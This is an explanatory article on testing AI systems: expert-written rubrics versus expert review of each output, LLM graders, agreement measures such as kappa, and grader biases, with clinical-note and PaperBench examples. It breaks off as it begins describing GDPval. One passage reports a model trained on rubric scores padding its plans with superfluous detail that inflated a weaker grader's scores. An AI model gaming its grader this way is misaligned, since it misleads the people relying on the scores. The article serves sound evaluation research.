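# Expert-written evaluation criteria and expert review of each output: cost, coverage and reliability in testing AI systems

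## Criteria fixed in advance and review of each output

Developers evaluate an AI system by running it on a set of tasks and judging the results. For some tasks an answer key is enough. Open-ended work, such as summarising a medical consultation or drafting a contract, has many acceptable results, and it takes an expert to tell a good result from a bad one. Experts can list what a good result must contain before testing starts, and software can then check any number of results against the list. Alternatively, experts can read the results themselves.

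An output is whatever the system produces and the evaluation judges, such as an answer, a document, a code change, or the record of an agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps on its own. A criterion is one statement that an output either satisfies or fails, or satisfies to a degree. A rubric is a set of criteria with weights or score levels, for one task or a class of tasks. A test suite is a set of criteria written as code, which runs against the output and returns pass or fail. Rubrics, checklists and tests are fixed criteria when experts settle them before anyone scores the outputs. In per-output review, a relevant expert reads and judges each output, or each one in a sample.

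### One clinical note, judged both ways

Canvas Medical, a maker of health-record software, has built a system that drafts clinical notes. It uses the transcript of a visit and the patient's chart to write the note that the doctor would otherwise type. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested the system with rubrics that clinicians wrote for individual visits.

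Suppose a patient mentions during a visit that he stopped taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, because it made him cough. A physician who writes fixed criteria reads the transcript and lists three: the note records that the patient stopped the drug (5 points), gives the cough as the reason (3 points), and does not repeat the allergy list already in the chart (1 point). An LLM grader, a large language model instructed to score outputs against given criteria, then scores the system's draft note. When the developers change the system a week later, the grader scores the new draft on the same criteria without further work from the physician. Under per-output review, the physician reads each draft beside the transcript and decides whether it is good enough, so she must review the new draft as well.

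Both approaches use criteria, but they differ in when the expert settles them and in whether an expert sees the output being scored. Some reviewers work from a written form, while others use criteria they have never put into words. Thompson writes in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality* that English teachers who quickly sort student papers by general impression agree consistently with one another, though researchers did not know which qualities decided the sorting. Grading can also change a reviewer's criteria, which researchers call criteria drift. For example, a physician might fail a draft because it mentions a stopped drug only in the last line, and discover in doing so that placement matters to her.

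Criteria can be fixed in advance even if the people writing them have already seen some outputs. The clinicians in the Canvas Medical study compared three to five sample notes for each visit before they wrote any criteria. By contrast, in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test set for rubric-based scoring, annotators worked from the user's instruction alone so that the responses could not influence the criteria. Both sets of criteria were fixed before scoring began.

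Experts can review each output during testing or in everyday use, but the review serves a different purpose in each. In testing, a physician's verdict on a draft note helps measure how well the system performs. Because the draft doesn't go into a patient's chart, the developers can choose who reads it, conceal which version of the system wrote it, and ask a second physician to read it too. In everyday use, a doctor reads the draft note of a visit that has just taken place and approves or corrects it before it takes effect. Her review guards against errors in that note, though she may have to fit it in between patients. Her corrections are useful data for the developers, but an approval without changes is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the draft was good or that she read it in a hurry. A high average score in testing can't replace her approval, because it doesn't show whether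 today's note is right.

### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

Every evaluation of this kind has an author, who decides which qualities count, and a scorer, who decides whether a given output has them. When experts review each output, one expert normally does both, often at nearly the same time. Fixing the criteria in advance separates the roles. An expert or a model can then fill each role, which gives four configurations.

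Shah and colleagues compare four ways of dividing the writing of criteria and the scoring of outputs between clinicians and models. They consider having a clinician do both the most valid arrangement, but too expensive to repeat for every new version of a system. Having a clinician write criteria for a model to apply uses expert judgement where they think it matters most. They call the reverse, in which a clinician scores against a model's criteria, inefficient. They recommend using models in both roles for routine checks, while keeping some clinician-written rubrics as the standard against which developers continue to test the model-written ones.

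Zhang and colleagues tested all four configurations on the same 100 pairs of responses, drawn at random from their test set. Two human annotators and Google's Gemini model each picked the better response in every pair, once with a human-written rubric and once with a Gemini-written one. Accuracy is the share of picks that matched the recorded human preference, and guessing would give 50%.

| Author of the criteria | Scorer | What remains of the expert's judgement | Accuracy in the test by Zhang and colleagues |
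|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | The choice of criteria and the reading of each output, including the chance to notice what no criterion mentions | 92% |
| Expert | Model | The choice of criteria and weights; no expert reads the outputs | 83% |
| Model | Expert | The reading of each output, confined to what a model thought worth checking | 61% |
| Model | Model | None directly, only what the model absorbed in training or from its instructions | 54% |

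Replacing human-written criteria with model-written ones lowered results by 31 points when people did the scoring and 29 when Gemini did. Replacing the human scorers with Gemini lowered results by 9 points with human-written criteria and 7 with model-written ones, but differences that small are hard to distinguish from chance on 100 pairs. The evidence that the author of the criteria matters is much stronger, because on the full set of 1,147 pairs, seven models gained between 22 and 28 points when they used human-written criteria instead of their own.

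Two features of the test limit how far the figures generalize. The pairs are deliberately hard, and many were chosen because the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary material. The scorers had experience evaluating language systems but were not physicians or lawyers, so the term "expert" in the table applies only loosely.

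In one of the cases, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric covered the accuracy of the calculation, so a response that assumed 3% and computed a figure beat one that asked for the rate. A careful person who follows the model's rubric will reach the same wrong verdict.

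A model's ability to reconstruct an expert's criteria seems to depend on the field and the method. Under a strict matching rule, the rubric generators that Zhang and colleagues tried recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each generator wrote matched no human criterion. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise reports that models missed the fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria in human rubrics for health questions. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) has better results from finance, partly because experts guided its generator, which stated both the expert's criterion and the expected value for 41%, 61% and 81% of the criteria in three benchmarks.

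An LLM can score responses much as the people who wrote the rubric would, but the agreement varies by type of criterion. For *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on privacy, safety and security, researchers wrote rubrics, scored one response per question themselves, and compared their scores with those of an LLM grader. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on criteria about delivery. The researchers had revised the wording of the delivery criteria until the match stopped improving, so these figures are for a rubric already tuned to its grader.

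### Reliability, validity and coverage

The approaches can be compared on reliability, validity and coverage. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent judgements of the same output agree. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality that evaluators want to measure. Coverage is the share of important behaviour that an evaluation can detect.

A score can be perfectly reliable and have no validity. Suppose the rubric for the patient who stopped his lisinopril has a single criterion on medication: the note names every drug that came up in the visit. The draft reads "continues lisinopril daily". A grader would award full marks every time because the drug is named, and a second grader would agree. The note is still wrong, in a way that could mislead the next doctor who opens the chart. The developers would believe they had measured accuracy when they had only measured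 whether drug names appear. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues' finding that repeated scoring of a note typically returned an identical score is evidence of reliability only.

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, re-examined the scores that three raters had given to six student essays and 24 essays by language models, all in Korean, on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays led by an average of 18.35 points, of which 8.19 (44.7%) came from spelling and suitable register. The raters agreed completely on the models' spelling, giving it the maximum score in all 72 ratings. Whether the total score is valid depends on what it is used to measure. It may be fair enough as a mark in a school language exam, but for measuring who had more to say, it gives a lot of weight to something language models rarely get wrong. Six student essays are too few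 to support much about students in general.

Gaps in coverage are harder to notice because the score doesn't show them. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that lacks an essential criterion, so a factual error in the response goes unchecked. If the draft note includes an invented family history of stroke, none of the physician's three criteria covers the error, and the draft can still earn nine points out of nine. A physician reading the note might catch the error, but she might also miss it, particularly late in a long batch. The coverage of a review therefore depends on what the reader knows and how closely she is reading.

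"Coverage" has a second meaning in this literature. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests its scoring software on ResearcherBench, a set of research questions. The benchmark's "coverage score" is the weighted share of criteria that an output satisfies, so an output can score 100% even when the rubric omits most of what matters.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of outputs on which two raters agree, and it flatters raters who pass nearly everything. Suppose two physicians review the same 100 notes, agree on 80 of them, and each pass 75. If they had handed out their passes at random, both would have passed a note 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time and both would have failed it 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. Chance alone therefore gives 62.5% agreement. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes the agreement above chance and divides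 it by the most that was available above chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.175 / 0.375 ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level of chance, and negative values are worse than chance. The same 80% agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how many notes each physician passes. If each passes 50 of the 100 notes, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If each passes 90, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is about −0.11. In the second case, each physician fails ten notes but no note is failed by both, which is a serious problem if the review is meant to find bad notes.

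Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM graders apply 931 criteria to the answers of three research systems. The graders agreed on 78.5% of the judgements, with a kappa of 0.53. Because a rubric splits quality into separate criteria, evaluators can compute kappa for each one and find those that need rewriting, which a single overall grade does not allow. Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time, while Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) applies both to a checklist that a person and several models filled in.

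Evaluators who rank outputs need another measure of agreement, such as Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. If two physicians rank ten notes and order 36 of the 45 pairs alike, tau is (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6.

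### Where rubrics and test suites come from

In the mid-15th century, a rubric was a heading in a book, according to *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article from ASCD, an association of educators. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the scoring rubrics that developers now use on language models to educational measurement.

A shared rubric is meant to reduce disagreement among graders, which can be large without one. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 readers, among them English teachers, lawyers, scientists and business executives, graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale with no common standard. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than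 half of the variation was random or personal to one reader. Much of the rest came from five "schools of thought", groups of readers who shared a standard. A rubric can raise agreement among such readers by imposing one school's standard on the others, but that agreement is not evidence that the right standard was chosen.

Test suites come from software engineering. A programmer writes tests that each run part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one, then reruns them all after each change. Scoring requires almost no judgement, since the same code should return the same verdict on the same output. However, the tests may still check the wrong things or too few of them. Few of the qualities that a physician looks for in a note can be tested this way. Rao and Callison-Burch assign rubrics to such tasks, where exact checks by a program cannot settle whether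 an output succeeds.

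## How experts write criteria and how outputs are scored against them

Shah and colleagues' study of clinical notes covers the whole procedure, from choosing visits to scoring drafts, and includes a test that each rubric had to pass before the researchers used it.

### Choosing cases and writing criteria

The twenty clinicians in the study wrote rubrics for 823 cases. Each case contains the transcript of a segment of a visit, the patient's note as it stood when the recording began, and the patient's longer record of diagnoses, drugs, allergies, surgery and family history. Clinicians need the note and the record to judge whether a draft repeats something already in the chart. The researchers took 736 cases from real visits by 168 patients and made up another 87 to cover situations that were rare in those visits, such as serious mental illness.

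About 61% of the cases were of low clinical severity, and 4.4%, or roughly 36 cases, were of high severity. So a system could handle severe cases badly and still have a good final average.

Two clinicians worked on each case independently. Each read the transcript and the record, compared sample drafts from different versions of the system, and marked the best and the worst. Each then wrote the criteria, starting from either a blank page or a draft rubric they could change freely. Every criterion is a sentence that begins "Reward for" and has a positive weight based on its clinical importance. The rubrics ranged from 1 to 15 criteria, with a median of five. Every rubric had to include one criterion that the note be complete relative to the transcript and another that it not repeat the chart.

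A criterion has to be clear to a grader that cannot ask its author what it means. With "Reward for handling the medication change well", the grader has to decide what "well" means, but "reward for recording that the patient stopped lisinopril" leaves little to interpret. In a survey after the study, the clinicians said the hardest things to turn into criteria were treatment plans, who said what, and the patient's emotions.

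### From criteria to a score

The LLM grader reads a draft and gives each criterion a satisfaction value from 0 to 1. The score is the weighted share of the criteria that the draft satisfies:

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, s is its satisfaction value, and k is the number of criteria. Suppose the patient who stopped taking lisinopril agreed with his doctor to start losartan, another blood-pressure drug, and to return in four weeks. The system's draft mentions the new drug but omits the return visit and the reason for the change.

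| Reward for | Weight | Satisfaction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording that the patient stopped lisinopril | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Recording the plan: start losartan, return in four weeks | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Giving the cough as the reason for stopping | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Covering everything else of importance in the transcript | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Not repeating what is already in the chart | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | | 10 |

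The draft scores 100 × 10 / 15, or 66.7%. If the physician had given the cough a weight of 1 instead of 3, the total weight would be 13 and the same draft would score 76.9%. A score of 67% therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the weights.

Because the formula adds points up, small successes can offset a serious error. A draft that reads "continues lisinopril daily" but is otherwise right would fail the criteria on stopping the drug and on the cough. It would still earn 7 of 15 points, or 46.7%, although a doctor might well reject it. One remedy is to allow negative weights, as Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software does. Penalties reduce the points earned, the divisor remains the sum of the positive weights, and any result below zero counts as zero. With a penalty of 6 for listing a drug the patient no longer takes, the same draft would score (7 − 6) / 15, or 6.7%. But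 a penalty only works for errors that the author foresaw, and the clinical-note rubrics had no penalties.

### Testing a rubric before using it

Each clinician picked the best and worst drafts before writing the rubric, so Shah and colleagues could check whether the rubric's scores matched that choice. The grader scored both drafts three times against the new rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best draft's lowest score was higher than the worst draft's highest score.

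Suppose the preferred draft scores 93, 87 and 93, and the rejected draft scores 67, 73 and 67. The rubric passes because the preferred draft's lowest score, 87, is higher than the rejected draft's highest, 73. If one run had given the rejected draft 87 instead of 73, the rubric would have failed, even though the averages would still be about 17 points apart. A rubric is therefore more likely to fail if its criteria are worded so loosely that the grader interprets them differently from one run to the next.

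The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 (53%) passed. The researchers then used 1,646 of these, two for each case. (In their cost accounts, they report 3,108 accepted rubrics rather than 3,060.) A rubric can fail because its criteria don't capture why the clinician preferred one draft, or because the drafts were nearly equal. One clinician described the struggle to separate such drafts as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference."

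Under the accepted rubrics, the preferred draft outscored the rejected one by a median of 82.9 points. The mean was 68.5, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 43 to 95.6. Only the size of the gaps is informative, because a rubric had to score the preferred draft higher to be accepted. The clinicians also had these same drafts in front of them while writing the rubrics. A stronger check would be to have a clinician rank new drafts of the same visit and see whether the rubric puts them in the same order.

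The test has other limits. It uses only the two extremes, so a rubric could pass and still order the drafts in between wrongly. A rubric can also pass because of a single criterion. If the rejected draft omits the stopped drug and the preferred one mentions it, the rubric will pass even if its other four criteria are useless. The weights can be far off as long as the preferred draft still scores higher. The standard is the clinician's own preference, which another clinician may not share. The two rubrics for a case often ranked the same drafts differently, as the figures on agreement between raters will show.

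Because the clinicians saw drafts first, they could write criteria for mistakes that the system really made, but this also tied the criteria to the mistakes of particular versions. The researchers scored seven successive versions. The median score was 83% to 84% for the first four and 94% to 95% for the last three, after the company moved to newer underlying models. In those last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. These scores don't show whether the drafts had no faults worth mentioning or had new faults that nobody had written a criterion for.

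Canvas Medical, which sells the system, paid the clinicians. Four of the nine authors are its employees or contractors, and the other five were among the clinicians who took part. The company had an interest in a method that shows its product improving, though that is not evidence that the results were distorted. All the results come from one system inside one health-record program. The authors have prepared the cases and rubrics for public release, which would let outsiders repeat the scoring.

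### A rubric with thousands of criteria

Five criteria may be enough for a clinical note, but much larger outputs can need many more. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and has to write code from scratch that reproduces its results. The researchers built a rubric for each of 20 papers from a 2024 conference, working with one of that paper's own authors each time. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total, and each took several weeks from first reading to final approval.

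Each rubric is a tree. The root is a broad statement, for example that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The next level lists the separate contributions, and the level below that lists the experiments behind each one. The authors kept splitting items until they thought an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The grader marks only these lowest items, as pass or fail, and the score of every higher item is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it.

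Suppose a paper has two contributions, weighted 3 and 1. The first has two equally weighted items, and the agent passes one, so that branch scores 50%. The second has one item, which the agent passes, so that branch scores 100%. The whole attempt scores (3 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 4, or 62.5%. Each item in the first branch is worth 37.5 points of the total because its weight depends on every level above it. In a large tree, the few decisions near the top therefore affect the score much more than any one of the thousands at the bottom.

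Each of the lowest items tests whether the code appears to implement a step correctly, whether a particular experiment ran, or whether the results match the paper's. Matching results alone would prove a replication, but the researchers wanted agents to earn credit for partial progress. They also released a cheaper version that grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 model's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so code that looks right is a rather poor guide to whether the whole replication works.

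Shah and colleagues tested the rubric and the grader together by comparing their results with a clinician's preference between two drafts. Starace and colleagues relied on the paper's author to approve the rubric, then tested the grader alone by comparing it with people who had applied the same criteria. If a paper's author left an important step out of the rubric, the PaperBench check would not reveal it, because the human markers would have used the same incomplete rubric.

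### When the criteria are code

To test whether an AI system can repair a bug, a programmer writes tests that trigger the bug, adds others for behaviour that already works and must stay working, and decides whether a repair has to pass all of them. The programmer can then check the suite itself, which should fail on the unrepaired code and pass on a repair the programmer knows to be good. A suite that meets this check can still be defective, for instance if it rejects a correct repair that works differently from the known one.

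Code works as a grader when whoever writes the criterion can specify exactly where the answer will be and what form it will take. One PaperBench criterion requires recorded results to show that removing a certain component lowers accuracy in every setup. A program can easily compare the numbers, but finding them is harder because each agent organises its files in its own way and may label the same experiment differently. Starace and colleagues contrast PaperBench with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, most of which come with a function that computes the score. They argue that no such function could cover the full range of work in replicating a paper.

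Before grading starts in PaperBench, the researchers copy the agent's work to a clean machine and run it there, so that results the agent typed into a file aren't mistaken for results of running the code. The LLM grader then reads the code, the run's log and its output files.

### What an LLM grader does

An LLM grader receives the task, the output, the criteria and an instruction on how to answer. It often adds a short explanation to each verdict. If the output is long, someone must also decide which parts the grader sees. PaperBench's grader ranks the agent's files by relevance to the criterion and reads only the top ten, so it can fail an agent for lacking something that is in the eleventh file.

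The answer format also affects the result. Rao and Callison-Burch's software accepts yes-or-no criteria, ordered levels and unordered categories, and the grader may also mark a criterion as impossible to assess. Suppose it marks the treatment plan criterion in the example above this way. If the software skips the criterion, the draft scores 8 of the remaining 11 points, or 72.7%. If the software counts it as a failure, the same draft scores 8 of 15, or 53.3%.

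Researchers measure a grader's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of people who applied the same criteria. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues marked attempts at five papers by hand and compared several models' verdicts with their own. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The researchers considered o3-mini good enough to use, though less accurate than an expert.

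For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, two experts and several models judged whether responses to 101 tasks met expert-written criteria. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.603 and 0.605, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535. On specific yes-or-no criteria, a good model grader can therefore agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. But a kappa near 0.6 still leaves many disagreements, both between experts and between experts and models.

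### RAND's comparison of grading methods

Given a rubric, it isn't obvious how best to put it to the grader. The whole rubric could go in at once, or each criterion could go in separately, and a model could rewrite the instructions first. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, tried five methods on four sets of material that people had already scored:

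- 235 persuasive essays by school students, on a scale of 1 to 6.
- 596 responses by language models to requests for harmful help, on a scale of 0 to 3.
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items.
- Logs of AI agents that tried to order DNA from a supplier, on a scale of 0 to 6.

The simplest method, which the report calls a single rubric, puts the task, the response and the scoring scale into one request. In the list-of-items method, the grader checks each required item in a separate request, and software adds up the results. In criteria decomposition, a model breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an algorithm tunes their weights on artificial examples. In a fourth method, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. In a fifth, software searches for the instructions that work best on artificial examples.

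The researchers measured error as the average distance between the grader's score and the human experts' score, adjusted so that scales of different lengths can be compared. On the 0-to-6 scale, a grader that is always one point off has an error of about 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

The headline reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, credited to using a single rubric, reflects the benefit of a better model more than that of the method, because the weaker graders also used a single rubric. The 9 points come from the DNA logs, where GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.038 and the small GPT-4.1 nano had 0.129. The reductions of 21 to 25 points come from the harmful requests, where five general-purpose models did better than Prometheus, an older model trained specially for grading.

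The methods can be compared when the model is the same. The table gives the errors of the strongest grader and one of the weaker ones, so lower numbers are better.

| Material | How the criteria were split | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, single rubric | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Model-written tree | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.180 |
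| Harmful requests | Model-written tree | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.133 | 0.387 |
| Biology answers | Experts' items, one at a time | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| DNA orders | Items, one at a time | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

Splitting criteria mostly made grading less accurate, especially where a model had written the smaller criteria. This is weak evidence about criteria written by experts. The biology set is the fairest test of those, because doctoral-level biologists wrote its items. The three weaker models had smaller errors there when they checked one item at a time, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had slightly larger ones, but most of these differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to keep track of many criteria at once.

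They also compared GPT-4.1 with people who were not experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants graded the 48 biology answers. After allowing for differences between individual graders, the model's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, though the biology difference could easily be chance. They stress that this is a pilot, with three people in each group. The study also can't show how a grader compares with a single expert, because it has no figure for how far one expert's score falls from the others'.

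All five graders in the main comparison are now old: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the small versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because of cost, speed and the difficulty of reproducing their results exactly.

### Tests with current graders

A more recent study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), tested newer models on 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are faster and cheaper members of current model families. The pairs came from seven public benchmarks, which the researchers divided into nine sets. Two sets, one of university chemistry answers and one of a chatbot's replies on health, use yes-or-no questions as criteria. In the other seven, most criteria have ordered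 levels.

On the yes-or-no criteria, the three graders matched the human verdict 70% to 80% of the time. On the chemistry answers they reached 76% to 79%, which is not obviously better than the 78.0% Gemini 3 Flash reached in Rao and Callison-Burch's earlier test on a different sample of the same data. Adding five worked examples to its instructions raised that to 80.7%. A small model that other researchers had trained for this specific task in 2024 scored 86.8%. Ambiguous criteria and doubtful human marks, which a more capable model can't fix, may be limiting agreement here.

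The graders had more difficulty with criteria scored on ordered levels. On a set of learners' essays, the three graders gave exactly the human level for 14%, 30% and 15% of the criteria, while an individual human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time. On a set of assistant replies, always giving the same level would have been right for 60% of the criteria, and all three graders did worse than that. These figures somewhat exaggerate the graders' weakness, because a grader that is consistently one level too low gets almost everything wrong on this measure but still ranks the outputs well. On four of the six sets with several raters, the graders' ordering agreed with the human labels at least as well as one rater's ordering agreed with the other raters'.

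The researchers also tried giving the graders the whole rubric at once, asking for more reasoning, and using a more expensive model from each company. None of these changes altered the overall pattern. Given this finding and RAND's mixed results, the case for separate requests rests mainly on diagnosis and less on accuracy. Separate verdicts let an evaluator see which criterion went wrong, but a single request can also return separate verdicts.

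### Strict and lenient graders

LLM graders make some systematic errors, which averaging over many outputs does not remove. One is being stricter than people about whether an output meets a criterion. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had 25 machine-learning experts judge research plans that language models had written for 100 research goals. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. They marked 79.8% of the criteria as satisfied for one model's plans and 73.8% for another's.

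The LLM graders followed a stricter rule than the experts. For each criterion, they listed any violations of seven general guidelines, which covered problems such as vagueness and overlooked flaws, and the plan met the criterion only if they found none. A plan that met a requirement only vaguely could therefore pass with the experts and fail with the graders. It is debatable which verdict is right, since an expert who gives credit for a vague mention may be too generous. An evaluator who wants the graders to apply the experts' threshold has to write it into the criterion.

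On ordered levels, current LLM graders were mostly stricter than people. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, all three graders placed outputs lower on average than the human raters did in six of the seven sets. On the learners' essays, the human raters gave one of the top two levels for 36.3% of the criteria, while no LLM grader did so for more than 4.2%. The reason may be that human raters share conventions that the written criteria don't state, for example that an essay can contain a few slips and still deserve the top level. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the errors and did not test it. They also reworded the criteria for the LLM graders, while the human raters used the original instructions.

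Graders can also be too lenient. Goel and colleagues found that small models they could run on their own machines were too lenient, and corrected this by telling the grader to list a plan's weaknesses first. In Rao and Callison-Burch's earlier study, Gemini 3 Flash scored chatbot conversations 0.17 higher than the reference labels on a scale of 0 to 1. A language model had written both the conversations and the labels, so this is weaker evidence about human standards. Whether grading is too strict or too lenient seems to depend on the grader, the criteria and the people the grader is compared with.

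A constant error has little effect on a comparison between two versions, because it raises or lowers both scores by about the same amount. But it can change whether a version meets a fixed threshold, such as 80% for release.

### Errors that favour certain outputs

Other errors favor some outputs over others, so they do not cancel out. LLM graders tend to prefer longer outputs, and a rubric adds to this bias because a longer text has more chances to touch on each criterion. When Goel and colleagues used rubric scores to train a model, its plans grew much longer until the researchers imposed a 750-word limit. Even with the limit, after about 120 steps the training grader's scores kept rising while a stronger grader's scores stopped improving. Later plans included superfluous detail that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores.

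Graders also recognise and favour their own text. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later research that linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the grader, so it may extend beyond a model's own output. The clinical-note study compared drafts by OpenAI and Anthropic models, so which company made the grader could affect the result. The clinicians' choices of best and worst draft are safer evidence for that comparison, because the clinicians didn't know which company's model had written each draft.

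The order in which a grader sees things can also affect its judgment. The best-known example is comparing two outputs, where their positions can decide the winner. Scoring each output separately avoids this, but the order of the answer options may still have an effect. Graders are usually given the options in shuffled order to counter this, with varying benefit. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned shuffling off, one grader's accuracy fell by 4.3 points, another's barely changed, and a third's rose by 4.6 points. They ran each setup once, so part of this is noise. The choice of model made a much larger difference, with accuracy ranging from 19% to 60%.

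A model can detect one kind of failure on a criterion much better than another. In that study, Gemini 3 Flash classified responses as too short, too long or about right. It detected 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An evaluator who saw only its overall accuracy of 81% on this criterion would not know that it missed most of the responses that were too long.

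### Why a second grader is a weak check

Agreement between LLM graders should raise confidence in a verdict less than agreement between two people who judged independently, because LLM graders' mistakes overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a different kind of commercial model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer, with no explanation. They compared 84 verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence against those of three LLM graders. The LLM graders had given the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

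Some of these may not be mistakes. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed with one another, so the "right" answer was uncertain. But the overlap also appeared on items where the raters had been unanimous, and on all seven sets with ordered levels, the automated graders agreed more with each other than with the human labels.

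Taking the middle verdict of several graders never beat the best single grader by a clear margin in this comparison. In the earlier study by Rao and Callison-Burch, a panel of graders from three model families matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time, while its best member alone matched them 60.4% of the time.

How far the graders' agreement can be trusted seems to depend on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared several graders with human raters on three rubrics. On the task-quality rubric, the best grader matched the human raters about as closely as they matched one another. On the two more subjective rubrics, even the best grader was much further from the human raters than they were from one another. *HelpBench* had found a similar difference between factual criteria and criteria about delivery. Agreement with experts can be especially weak when the question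 is broad. In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, the majority of three leading models agreed with the majority of experts on which of two plans was better overall at a kappa of only 0.297.

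## How experts review outputs one at a time

An expert can judge which of two drafts is better without first setting out separate criteria. How much weight her judgment deserves depends on which outputs she reads, what she knows about them and how she records her decision.

### The steps of a review

Suppose developers want to know whether a new version of their system writes better clinical notes than the old one. They first choose which patient visits to use. If they pick by hand, they may favour visits that the new version handles well, so a random sample is safer. But a random sample can miss rare errors. If 1% of notes contain a dangerous error, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The developers can add cases from groups where they expect such errors, such as patients who take many drugs, as long as they give those cases less weight in the average.

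Next, they remove the version's name from each draft, because a physician who expects the new version to be better may read it more generously. Physicians may still recognise the version by its style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* covers an experiment by Kaur and colleagues with 20 replies to patients, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. Participants correctly identified 73% of the GPT replies and 50% of the doctors' replies, or about 62% overall. Guessing would give 50%, so hiding the source partly worked.

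The physician also needs the transcript, because without it she can't tell whether a note that reads "continues lisinopril daily" matches what the patient said. If she compares two drafts, the developers should randomize which one she sees first, in case the order sways her.

She can score each draft, choose the better of two, or accept or reject each one. Scores show how far apart two drafts are, but one physician's 7 may be another's 5. Choosing between two drafts avoids this problem, since a harsh reader and a lenient one can still prefer the same draft, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. Accepting or rejecting a draft does show this, and it is the decision a doctor faces in everyday use, but a draft with one serious omission gets the same verdict as one that is wrong throughout.

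Written reasons make it harder to give a verdict without reading the draft, and developers can use them to see what to fix. Finally, some drafts need more than one reader, because a single physician may be careless or have unusual standards. The readers should decide separately before they see each other's verdicts, or the more confident one may sway the other. If they disagree, the developers can take a majority vote or bring in another reader. In a study of GPT-4's replies to messages from teenage patients and their families, Tse and colleagues had two paediatricians review the replies and a third resolve their differences.

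### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied most of these steps to professional work in *GDPval*. They collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting and software development. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by a professional. The contributors had an average of 14 years' experience, and the average task takes a professional about seven hours.

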